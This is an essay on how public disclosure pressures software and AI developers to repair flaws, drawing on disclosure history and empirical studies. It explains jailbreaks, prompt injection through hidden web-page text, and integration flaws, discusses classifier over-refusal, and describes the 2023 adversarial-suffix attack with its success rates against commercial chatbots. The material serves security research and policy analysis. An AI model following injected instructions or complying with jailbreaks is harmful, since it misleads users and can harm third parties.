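# Public disclosure as pressure on AI developers to fix safety flaws

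## How publicity is supposed to force repairs, and what repairing an AI system means

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about a security flaw in a product. Computer security researchers have argued about it for more than thirty years, mostly over whom to tell first and how long to wait before telling everyone. Full disclosure means publishing the details as early as possible, whether or not a fix exists. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor (the company that makes the product) first, and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. A private report goes only to the vendor or a body working with it. People who find ways around the safeguards of AI systems now face the same choices, and the central claim from computer security, that vendors repair flaws faster once the flaws are public, is now applied to AI too.

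### The argument for publishing

Publicity is supposed to force repairs because vendors otherwise have little reason to make them. Repairing a flaw takes engineers' time and testing, and sometimes delays a product. Leaving it open does the vendor little harm, because attackers mostly break into users' machines, not the vendor's. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the party who could prevent it. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and prominent defender of full disclosure, built his case on this point. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), he argues that a smart vendor treats a flaw as a public relations problem more than a software problem, so users who want patches should make the public relations problem worse.

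As long as only a researcher and the vendor know of a flaw, the vendor faces no customer complaints or press coverage and can hope that nobody else finds it. Once the flaw is published, attackers read the details and start using them, and customers ask when the patch is coming. The coverage hurts the vendor's reputation, and a quick patch is the one way to get better coverage. The vendor then has a self-interested reason to fix the flaw, even if it cares no more about its users than before.

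On Schneier's account, companies patched flaws only when researchers published complete details. Researchers had first sent the details privately to the companies, which ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed but withheld the details, and the companies called the flaws theoretical. In an earlier essay, *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), Schneier argued that demonstration code has a second use, because it is the only way to verify that a patch fixed the flaw.

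Disclosure also has a slower effect. Schneier (2008) argued in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* that companies build only as much security as their customers know to ask for, so buyers learn from each published flaw what to demand next time. All of these arguments come from a party to the dispute, and economists have since tested the claim about patching speed with data.

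### From Bugtraq to deadlines

In the early years of computer networks, security flaws were normally kept secret. CERT, a clearing house for flaws founded in 1988, checked the reports it received, alerted the vendors and published only once a fix was ready. A vendor that never produced a fix therefore never faced publication, and Schneier says many flaws stayed open for years. Scott Chasin started the mailing list Bugtraq in November 1993, partly out of frustration with CERT, and people posted flaws there whether or not the vendor had responded. By February 2000 it had over 40,000 subscribers. Some of them came to think the list had got worse, and in July 2002 Len Rose created a rival called Full Disclosure.

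Vendors complained that nobody gave them a chance to respond. In June 2000, the researcher rain forest puppy answered with a written policy that anyone could use, posted to Bugtraq as *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000). The second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), gave the vendor five working days to answer the researcher's email, not to fix the flaw. The researcher was expected to delay publication if the vendor replied, gave workable reasons for needing more time and sent updates at least every five working days, and to publish if the vendor went silent. That October, CERT stopped waiting indefinitely for vendors and undertook to publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with some room for exceptions (CERT/CC, 2000).

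RFPolicy lasted longer as a template for later policies than as a rule that people followed. Steven Christey, who co-wrote a draft standard for "responsible disclosure", said that much of the draft was based on RFPolicy. Christey's *it's all about timing* (2002) called RFPolicy an excellent document with too little on the vendor's duties. Researchers disliked the word "responsible" because it assumes that the vendor's side of the dispute is right. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced it with "coordinated", and accepted that details might be published before a patch if attacks were already under way.

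Researchers used to pressure companies to fix flaws by publishing them immediately, but now they set a deadline and publish when it passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, made 90 days the common standard. From 2021 it allowed another 30 days for a finished patch to reach users, but it has since dropped that extension. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, because AI tools help attackers find the same flaws sooner and turn a patch into an attack almost immediately. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* (2026) describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand encountered both problems within weeks. He was the eleventh person in six weeks to report the same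 flaw in an online shop, and he used a language model to help build a working attack from a published patch in half an hour.

AI developers now also report flaws in other companies' software. From January 2027, Anthropic will give vendors 30 days before it discloses serious flaws, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that the change does not generally cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) also deals with third-party software and sets no default deadline. Neither policy commits the company to a timetable for repairing its own models.

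Schneier thought it was a good idea to tell vendors about a flaw before telling the public, but only as long as vendors faced the threat of full disclosure.

### The case against

Scott Culp ran Microsoft's security response centre when five computer worms, including Code Red and Nimda, did what he estimated to be billions of dollars of damage. His *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) blamed the people who had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws. He wrote that the worms used the published techniques, and in some cases the same file names and identical code. He argued that the instructions didn't help administrators, who need a patch and not an explanation of the attack. He also argued that the publicity hadn't led users to protect themselves, since few had installed the patches, some of which had been available for as long as a year.

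That last fact is strong evidence that publication helps attackers before users are protected. But it doesn't show whether the vendors would have written those patches without the pressure, which was the point in dispute. Schneier pointed out in his reply that Culp's essay did not promise a prompt fix for flaws reported privately.

Other objections concern the quality of the repair. Microsoft warned in its 2010 post that an update that fails for even 1% of customers could affect millions of people, so testing takes time that outsiders don't see. Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline might push them to fix the bugs it reported ahead of more serious ones. Marcus Ranum, another security veteran, thought the whole practice was a marketing ploy that had fostered a grey market in attack tools, according to a Bugtraq notice, smcalearney's *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (2007).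 In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

Some supporters of disclosure acknowledge that it does harm. Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* asks readers to admit that full disclosure helps attackers, but argues that without it, many vendors would hide flaws and avoid the expense of patching. Schneier himself called it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to hand out easy-to-use attack tools.

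His 2001 essay also compares secrecy and publication by plotting the danger from a flaw over time. The danger rises when someone discovers the flaw, again when the news spreads, and steeply when somebody writes a tool that anyone can run. It falls when the patch comes out, but never to zero, because some users don't install it. He called the area under this curve the window of exposure, and both sides of the dispute want it to be small. Secrecy keeps the danger low but may let it last for years, while publication increases the danger but, if the argument is right, shortens it. If publication makes an open flaw ten times as dangerous on any given day, it reduces total exposure only if it cuts the flaw's remaining life to less than a tenth of what it would have been. The dispute therefore depends on how much publication helps attackers and how much it hurries the vendor, and either could differ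 between a chatbot and an operating system.

### Three ways for an AI system to go wrong

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot is told never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks it for a short play in which a character reads the last page aloud, and the chatbot names the murderer. If the same trick worked on a wide range of blocked requests, it would be a universal jailbreak.

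Prompt injection places instructions in material that an AI system reads. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe from a website, and the page includes white text on a white background telling AI systems to recommend the site's own saucepans. The assistant recommends them, and the user, who typed nothing unusual, cannot see why. This happens because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, with no reliable way to separate instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

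An integration flaw is in the software around the model, including its permissions, tools, and network access. Suppose a company sets up an assistant to answer questions about the office calendar, but the assistant's account can also delete entries. If the model makes an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a request, it can delete Thursday's meetings because the account has permission to do so. The last two kinds of flaw often occur together, because hidden text does much more harm when the system that reads it can also send messages or run programs.

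Prompt injection and badly set permissions hurt customers, who can complain or leave, as in the software case. Jailbreaks are often carried out by customers, and the people at risk are third parties who have no subscription to cancel. Other customers are more likely to complain about the repair, if it makes the chatbot refuse reasonable requests. So for jailbreaks, customer pressure, one of the three pressures in the original argument, is weak or even discourages repair, and reputation or a government has to make up for it.

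### What a developer can change

Retraining changes the model itself. The developer collects examples of the attack, pairs them with the answers the model should have given, and trains the model on these pairs. This makes the right answers more likely but does not guarantee them. A model trained to resist an attack written as a request for a play may still fail when the attack is written as a request for a crossword clue, and the developer cannot list every variant in advance. Retraining also takes time and can change behaviour unrelated to the flaw.

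A developer can instead add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful, or tighten an existing one. Classifiers typically score each text and block any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. When attacks are rare, most of the blocked requests can be harmless. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches all 100 but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest turns away about 10,000 harmless requests, or 100 for each attack. Blocking harmless requests because safeguards are too strict is called over-refusal, and it is the usual side effect of this repair. The classifier is also a trained model, so an attacker can look for harmful wording that it fails to flag.

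Blocking a string takes less work but is cruder. The developer adds a rule that rejects a particular phrase, and the published demonstration stops working within the hour. Misspelling or translating the phrase may well make the demonstration work again.

Such a change is often cosmetic. It stops the published demonstration but leaves the underlying weakness. Retraining can be cosmetic too, if the developer trains on the published examples and little else. Software vendors made cosmetic fixes long before chatbots. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) describes how a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors kept paying for the same bugs, because vendors shipped "placebo" patches that attackers could get around. The programme responded by cutting its deadline for flaws that came from a failed patch from 120 days to as little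 as 30. Publicity encourages cosmetic fixes because the public can easily see whether the published demonstration still works, but much less easily whether similar attacks do.

Removing a permission closes the flaw, provided the developer has found every route to the same action. If the calendar assistant's account can no longer delete entries, no wording will make the assistant delete one, because ordinary software enforces the limit. Withdrawing the feature also closes the flaw, but users lose everything useful the feature did. Retraining and classifiers only make a failure rarer or harder to produce. That can still help a great deal, because a jailbreak that takes an expert a month is a smaller problem than one a teenager can copy from a forum.

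Developers can usually repair an integration flaw in the ordinary sense, but they can't repair a jailbreak that way. Prompt injection falls between the two, because a developer who cannot stop the model from following hidden instructions can still limit what it can do afterwards.

### Where AI differs from ordinary software

Most large AI models are hosted, meaning that they run on the developer's servers and users reach them over the internet. A change to a hosted model or its classifier can reach every user at once. Fixes to installed software take longer. A chip maker's fix, for example, has to go through the phone maker before it reaches the phone, and Tim Willis of Project Zero (2025) insisted that the flaw is not fixed for the user until then. Much of Culp's evidence came from this delay between writing a patch and installing it. For a hosted model the delay nearly disappears, as does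 the published patch that attackers study for clues, so publication should be safer than it was in 2001. This does not apply to models that anyone can download, because old copies stay in circulation, or to programs, such as coding agents (AI systems that read, write and run code with some independence), that are partly installed on the user's machine.

The other difference, which has the opposite effect, is that no developer or researcher has found a method that makes a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Software disclosure practices, from 45-day deadlines to CVE identifiers (public labels for single software vulnerabilities), are designed for flaws that somebody can eventually mark as closed. It is unclear what a vendor should have done about a jailbreak by day 90. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, urged the programmes that receive AI reports to decide whether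 universal jailbreaks count, and what waiting period makes sense when the flaw affects "every API consumer" (everyone whose software calls the model).

The argument for publishing a flaw depends mainly on someone being able to repair it. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) describes a hypothetical flaw in a medical implant whose maker has gone out of business, leaving nobody to pressure and nobody who can patch it. By assumption, nobody will ever exploit the flaw either. Patients have a right to know about it, but some might have a useful device removed out of needless fear, and the paper gives strong arguments both for and against disclosure. Schneier also made an exception for critical systems that are hard to fix and whose failure would do serious harm, such as air traffic control. Jailbreaks only partly fit that exception, because AI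 developers are still in business and can make the attacks harder, and most of what a jailbroken chatbot might say would do little harm. The exception has some force for the few subjects where the harm would be greater.

Four questions help establish, case by case, whether publicity forced a repair. The first is who knew of the flaw and when. The time to fix runs from the first report to the developer's first effective change, and publicity deserves less of the credit if engineers had the repair half built before the story broke. The second is what the developer changed, since an announcement can call a flaw "fixed" whether the developer removed a permission or only blocked a phrase. The third is whether the change held. The best evidence comes from someone outside the company who tries variants of the attack some weeks later. A demonstration that no longer runs is weaker evidence. The fourth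 is how the repair and the disclosure affected users. The system may refuse harmless requests or lose a feature, and people who read the disclosure may attack users before the developer acts.

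## What studies of software vendors found

Economists could test the claim about patching speed because dated records of software flaws existed. CERT recorded the flaws it handled and how vendors responded, and SecurityFocus, which by then ran Bugtraq, kept its own archive. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined the two in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* to see whether vendors patch sooner once a flaw is public.

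### How much sooner the patch comes

The study compares flaws that were already public with flaws that only the vendor knew about. A flaw can count in both groups, because it may stay private for weeks and then become public before the patch is ready. The study measures the hazard rate, which is the chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment if it hasn't already done so. This measure can include flaws that were still unpatched when the study ended. Those are the worst cases, and a plain average of fix times would have to leave them out.

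Disclosure raised the rate at which vendors released patches for flaws that were still open by nearly two and a half times. Open-source projects patched faster than vendors of closed software, and severe flaws got patches sooner than mild ones. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that had not come through CERT. Repeating the analysis on another public data set gave consistent results.

Later papers sometimes put the gain from instant disclosure at 35 days. The team's 2005 draft, *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues), and its 2006 conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues), both give "almost 29 days". Their abstracts also report that disclosure makes vendors 137% more likely to patch, or 2.37 times as likely, which fits the 2010 result. The 2010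 abstract gives no number of days. Since 35 appears in none of the three abstracts, 29 days is the safer figure to cite, with the 2005 and 2006 versions as its source.

The two numbers could fit together if the average delay fell from about 50 days to about 21, which is 29 days shorter. This assumes that the chance of a patch is the same every day, so that raising it 2.37-fold divides the average delay by 2.37. Real patching is less regular, so these averages are not estimates from the paper.

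### Why public and private flaws are hard to compare

Researchers often publish a flaw because they told the vendor first and heard nothing back, a practice that RFPolicy made a rule. Published flaws are therefore not a random sample, and include many that the vendor was already neglecting.

Comparing average patch times can make publicity seem to slow vendors down even when it prompts them to act. Suppose researchers privately report 100 flaws to a vendor, which patches 80 on day 20 and ignores the other 20. The researchers publish those 20 on day 90, and the vendor patches them all on day 100. The flaws that stayed private took an average of 20 days to patch and the published ones took 100, even though publicity led the vendor to patch flaws it had ignored for three months.

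A hazard rate corrects this mistake by counting the first 90 days of the ignored flaws as private time. In private, the vendor patched 80 flaws over 3,400 flaw-days (80 flaws for 20 days each, plus 20 flaws for 90 days each), or about 2.4% a day. In public, it patched 20 flaws over 200 flaw-days, or 10% a day. By this measure, publicity quadrupled the patching rate in the same invented records.

*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the software blog Shape of Code, plots data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora's team had released. In the raw data, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones. The post suggests this may be because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors deal with those first. It also includes a regression meant to correct for severity, but according to the post the model fits very poorly,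 so the analysis can't establish whether disclosure makes vendors patch faster.

Even the hazard method corrects only for what the records contain. If a researcher publishes because the vendor has said that a patch is days away, publication will appear to have sped up a patch that was already nearly finished. If newspapers cover only alarming flaws, vendors might have fixed those quickly without the coverage. Arora's team recognized a similar problem in their 2005 abstract, where they wrote that slower patching outside CERT might reflect unmeasured differences in severity and importance. The 2006 abstract mentions only CERT's better contacts with vendors and the value of its analysis.

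Vendors have since made the comparison harder by paying for private reports. In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026) describe how bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws only if they report them privately. As a result, few flaws become public before a patch exists. In *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?*, Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues (2019) examined 2,470 patched flaws in Android, Google's phone system, and found that 94% were patched before public disclosure or in the same month. The other 6% are unlikely to be typical. The sample also leaves out flaws that Google never patched, which matter most to the argument for publishing.

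### The vendor's choice, in an invented example

A small model shows why pressure should speed up a repair, and when it won't. The numbers are illustrative and come from no study. A vendor that patches a flaw in T days pays two costs, here in thousands of dollars. Haste costs k/T, because a faster patch takes more engineers away from other work. Delay costs rT, where r is what each day with the flaw open costs the vendor in complaints and lost reputation. The vendor picks T to minimise

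k/T + rT

The slope of this curve is −k/T² + r, which is zero when T = √(k/r). If k is 3,600 and r is 1 while the flaw is private, the vendor patches in 60 days. Raising r to 4 through publication shortens this to 30 days. Because of the square root, four times the pressure only halves the delay, and getting down to 15 days would take sixteen times the original pressure.

Suppose the vendor can also buy a cheap partial fix. It costs 100, works at once and removes 80% of the daily cost of delay, because the published demonstration stops working and press coverage ends. While the flaw is private, the vendor doesn't buy the partial fix, since it would raise the total cost from 120 to about 154. Once the flaw is public, the partial fix lowers the total from 240 to about 207, so the vendor buys it. But this cuts the daily cost of delay, r, from 4 to 0.8, which moves the best date for the complete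 patch from day 30 to day 67, a week later than if nobody had published anything.

If no complete fix exists, the square root no longer matters. If public interest lasts 90 days, doing nothing about the public flaw costs the vendor 360, and the partial fix reduces that to 172. The vendor therefore makes the partial fix on the first day, and anyone who measures time to fix will conclude that publicity worked very well. More pressure makes the partial fix even more worthwhile to the vendor, but it can't produce a complete fix when nobody knows how to make one.

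Which partial fix a vendor chooses depends on what outsiders check. For example, a vendor facing bad publicity that would cost it 360 might choose between a phrase filter that costs 100 and stops 10% of attacks, and a round of retraining that costs 150 and stops 60%. If reporters only retry the published demonstration, either fix ends 80% of the bad publicity, so the vendor picks the cheaper filter. If reporters try variants, and the bad publicity falls only in proportion to the attacks stopped, the filter saves just 36 while retraining saves 216, so the vendor retrains the model. Publicity can therefore still improve safeguards that can't be made perfect, provided that somebody keeps testing after the first announcement.

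The little evidence from Microsoft's own record suggests that faster patches weren't worse, although the company had warned that haste might produce bad ones. MCPmag's *Security Watch* (2006) looked at Microsoft's patches from 2003 to 2005 and judged that the company worked faster on flaws that others had disclosed and "appeared to get it done more correctly". Microsoft had to reissue eight patches in 2003 and six in each of the next two years. On average, the reissued patches had taken longer than its patches for disclosed flaws, so the failures weren't concentrated among the most hurried work. This evidence is limited to 20 reissued patches at one company.

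The daily cost r is hard to observe directly. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, looked for it in share prices by comparing a vendor's return around the day of an announcement with the return predicted from the wider market. The 2007 journal version put the average loss at about 0.6% of the share price, with a larger loss when the vendor had no patch ready. That extra loss is essential to the argument for publishing, because a penalty that is the same for patched and unpatched flaws gives a vendor no reason to hurry. This pressure works only on companies with traded shares. Customers who can switch to a competitor ought to add to it, though Jo's study of web browsers, as Farhang and colleagues summarise it, found that vendors responded better in more concentrated markets.

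### What attackers do with the details

Arora's group studied attackers as well as vendors. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (2004), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues set out to test how disclosure and patches change the tendency to attack and to patch. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang followed this up with *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), which used attacks recorded on honeypots, decoy computers set up for attackers to find.

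On average, flaws that were both public and patched drew more attacks than either secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Attacks jumped and then tailed off when a vendor patched a secret flaw, but fell when it patched one that was already public. So part of the harm that critics blame on disclosure comes from the patch, and a vendor that fixes installed software can't avoid that part by keeping the flaw secret.

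Mitra and Ransbotham compared full disclosure with more limited channels in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). After full disclosure, the first attack came sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change. Earlier attacks can do more damage even at the same volume, because fewer users have a patch. The effect was stronger when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders had too much to handle.

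Other researchers have compared how quickly attackers exploit flaws with how quickly defenders patch them. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that attackers were faster in about nine of 15 months and defenders were faster in the other six. The timing of attack code could give either side the advantage. All this supports Culp's complaint that publication helps attackers before it protects users.

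### Why a deadline can beat both extremes

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled the trade-off between faster patches and earlier attacks. A social planner, representing a body such as CERT, decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor sees that decision before choosing when to release its patch. Left alone, the vendor usually patches later than would be best for society, because part of the harm falls on its users. The planner can speed up the patch by shortening the secret period, but if that period ends before the patch is ready, attackers learn the details while users have no protection. The best policy is usually to disclose after a delay, because permanent secrecy takes the pressure off the vendor and instant disclosure exposes users the whole time the patch is being developed.

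The invented vendor from earlier has a daily cost of 1 while the flaw is secret and 4 once it is public. Under instant disclosure it patches on day 30, and users spend all 30 days exposed to attackers who have the details. If the planner sets a 45-day deadline instead, the vendor patches on day 45, just before its costs go up, and users avoid that exposure. A 30-day deadline also avoids it, and the patch arrives on day 30, as fast as under instant disclosure. A 20-day deadline gains nothing, because the vendor still needs until day 30 and the details are public for the last ten days. In this example the benefit comes entirely from the threat of publication, which the planner hardly ever has to carry out. This is close to Schneier's own position on telling vendors first.

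In the 2008 model, more time does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off a feature, the planner can set a shorter secret period because those users benefit from early warning. Workarounds can still leave society worse off overall, because users who can't apply them are still exposed to attackers.

Nizovtsev and Thursby modelled the choices of the people who find flaws rather than those of a planner. Guo, Yang and Babar (2020), in *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay*, report their finding that full disclosure can be an equilibrium strategy, meaning that nobody can do better by changing course alone. A finder who believes that others have probably found the flaw already, and that the vendor will be slow to fix it, may reasonably publish. This explains why well-meaning people keep publishing flaws,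 but it doesn't show that disclosure makes everyone safer, since an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Nizovtsev and Thursby also thought that the pressure of instant disclosure might lead vendors to write better software in the long run, a benefit that models of a single patch leave out.

### Project Zero's deadline in practice

Since 2014, Google's Project Zero has given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The deadline applies whether or not the vendor cooperates. This removes one source of selection bias, because researchers don't publish only when they have lost patience. In *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022), Ryan Schoen counted 376 flaws that the team had reported under the deadline from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed about 93% of them. The average time to fix was 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Over the whole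 period, Linux averaged 25 days, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83.

A vendor that averages 83 days against a 90-day limit looks very much like the invented vendor that finishes just in time. But Project Zero has no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline, so its data can't be used to measure how much of the speed comes from the deadline. Vendors may have become faster for other reasons, and they may give Project Zero special treatment because it is known for publishing flaws. Such treatment would still be an effect of publicity, but an unknown researcher with the same deadline might not receive it.

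In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that a flaw exists about a week after reporting it. The team names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but withholds the technical details. Willis presented the trial mainly as a way to help companies that build on other people's software and often learn of a fix late. Google has had this problem itself. Farhang and colleagues found that fixes from the chip maker Qualcomm took an average of 308 days to reach Android's security bulletins, and fixes from Linux took 325. Those fixes were already public, so a public record doesn't seem to make companies act faster if no customers or journalists are reading it.

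The trial also separates pressure on the vendor from instructions for the attacker, which full disclosure delivers together. Schneier says vendors once dismissed bare announcements as theoretical, but that is harder to do when the announcement comes from Google with a date for releasing the details. An early notice does tell attackers which product to search, and this hint is more useful now that AI models can do the searching.

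### More disclosures in 2026, without more attacks

Project Glasswing is a recent test of whether more disclosure leads to more attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could search their own code and open-source software. Anthropic's terms already barred firms controlled from China and Russia, so *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares firms that had the model, such as Microsoft and Cisco, to firms that did not, such as Huawei and Lenovo.

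Firms with access to Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. High-impact disclosures rose by about 150%. Vendors took no longer than before to fix reported flaws, even though there were many more of them. Outside researchers without access to Mythos who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and moved to other vendors' products.

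After the launch, the number of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited did not change compared with large firms outside China. If disclosure mostly helped attackers, publishing so many more flaws should have led to many more attacks. The share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%, or about two thirds. Much of this fall came from the larger total, because a firm that publishes two and a half times as many flaws will see the exploited share drop by 60% if attackers exploit as many as before. Most of the decline in the share was in zero-days, flaws that attackers are already using when the public first hears of them. Mosk interprets this as a sign that the firms were finding flaws that attackers had not yet found.

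Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. Mosk counts published flaws, not all the flaws the firms found, and can see when vendors released fixes but not when users installed them. The study is also limited as evidence in the dispute over full disclosure, because much of the increase came from vendors searching their own products, and they could choose when to publish. Disclosure on those terms appears to be safe, even in large quantities, but the study doesn't show what happens when an outsider publishes a flaw that the vendor wanted to keep quiet.

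### Whether secrecy still works when anyone can run the same search

Coordinated disclosure relies on an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. The embargo protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw. In April and May 2026, open-source maintainers argued on the oss-security mailing list about whether embargoes still protect users now that many people use the same AI models to search the same code for flaws.

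Embargoes were already leaking before AI made the problem worse. Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues (2020), in *The Sound of Silence*, studied the Linux kernel, whose developers normally discuss every change on public mailing lists but prepare security fixes in private. A change that appears in the code without earlier public discussion therefore stands out. By searching for such changes over seven months, as an attacker could have done, the researchers found 29 that fixed 12 flaws, between 2 and 179 days before public disclosure.

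Jeremy Stanley coordinates flaw reports for several large projects, with a maximum embargo of 90 days. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), he describes processes "bursting at the seams" under the number of new reports. Handling them all in private was leading to accidental early disclosures, and developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. He thought the whole community could help if he made reports public on arrival. Colleagues gave him reasons to keep embargoes. Some AI companies promise in their contracts not to train on customers' prompts, and new data takes about six months to get into a public model anyway, which is longer than the embargo. They also pointed out that these services are slow and expensive, so others could find the same flaw with the same model only if they had enough time and money. Stanley decided to keep reminding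 colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

Jacob Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, is less willing to accept embargoes, arguing that if one person found a flaw with a widely available tool, another can too. An honest second finder will send the project a duplicate report, but a dishonest one will start attacks while the maintainers are still keeping the flaw secret. Keeping it secret also takes work, which can delay the patch. Bachmeyer therefore thinks maintainers who get a duplicate report should drop the embargo and hurry. Bachmeyer had in mind cases like that of Himanshu Anand, who was the eleventh person in six weeks to report one flaw. An account named ROI AI argued the opposite on the list, saying that publishing reports puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. Bachmeyer suspected that a machine had written the message to promote a product.

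How long an embargo should last depends on the daily chance that someone hostile finds the same flaw, and nobody on the list had a measurement of it. If the chance is 0.1% a day, a 90-day embargo fails about 9% of the time, and most people would accept that for an orderly fix. If it is 2% a day, the embargo fails 84% of the time. Cutting the embargo to 30 days, as Project Zero plans to do in 2028, would lower that failure rate to 45%. The daily chance is surely different for a shallow mistake that every model spots and a deep one that took an expert a month to find.

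A shorter embargo also requires faster repairs, and AI has mixed effects on repair speed. Gal-Or and colleagues point out that AI speeds up the drafting of patches but adds to the work of checking reports and testing fixes. When that work piles up, an embargo does more to contain the risk, but it also keeps users uninformed for longer. Attackers may notice the backlog too, since Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure sped up attacks most when many flaws were arriving at once.

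## Published jailbreak papers and what the developers changed

When academic researchers began breaking the safeguards of chatbots, some of them followed the custom for disclosing software flaws, which is to tell the developer, wait, and then publish, although nobody could say what a patch would look like. Three papers from 2023 and 2024 are documented well enough to trace from first report to repair. One team found strings of characters that get chatbots to answer requests they should refuse, another got ChatGPT to reproduce text from its training data, and a third recovered part of a commercial model through the interface that paying customers use. Only the first attack is strictly a jailbreak. The third is a useful comparison because it is closer to an ordinary software flaw.

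### How to test for a cosmetic fix

An outsider can test a developer's fix by rerunning the published attack verbatim. If it fails, they can try paraphrasing it, and then try new attacks built by the same method, which the developer cannot have seen. If the new attacks work as often as such attacks did before the fix, the underlying flaw remains, even if the published attack and its paraphrases all fail.

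Suppose the bookshop says it has fixed the chatbot that gave away the murderer's name when a customer asked for a short play. The tester asks for the same play again, then rewords the request, and then asks the question through another kind of fiction, such as a letter between two characters. If the chatbot refuses both plays but answers the letter, the fix covers only plays, and the chatbot can still be tricked with other fiction.

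Models answer partly at random, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that the developer fixed the flaw. If an attack used to work 40% of the time, it would still fail five times in a row about 8% of the time without any repair, and ten times in a row about 0.6% of the time. The tester needs the old success rate for comparison, and has to record the date and the model version because a developer can replace a hosted model without telling anyone.

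Some jailbreak methods can't be blocked completely. For those, the tester can ask how much more money, time or skill it takes to create a new jailbreak of the same kind than it did before the fix.

### Adversarial suffixes, July 2023

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search for jailbreaks, which people had been doing by hand. Their program searched for a suffix, a string of characters that makes a model likely to begin its answer by agreeing when added to the end of a forbidden request. A model that has begun by agreeing usually carries on. The search needs access to a model's internals, so the team ran it on open models, which anyone can download. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the co-author Matt Fredrikson says they hadn't set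 out to attack commercial chatbots. Zifan Wang tried a suffix on ChatGPT, and to the team's surprise it worked.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) reports how well suffixes found using open models worked on commercial models when added to harmful requests. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of 388 such requests when asked plainly, and with 86.6% when the researchers tried all their suffixes in turn. The rate rose from 8% to 46.9% for GPT-4 and from zero to 66% for Google's PaLM-2. Anthropic's Claude 2 complied with only 2.1%, but the researchers doubted that this showed it was more resistant. The open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so the suffixes may have been best suited to ChatGPT.

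The paper came out on Thursday 27 July 2023. The team had shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, but Metz (2023), who covered the paper for the New York Times, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had heard about the methods only "earlier in the week". They therefore had at most a few days' notice, compared with the 45 days CERT gave software vendors. Some people at Google may have known for longer, since two of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind. In their statements to Metz, the companies named no specific change or date. Anthropic said it was researching ways to block such attacks, OpenAI said it was always working on robustness, and Google said it would keep improving the guardrails already in its chatbot, Bard.

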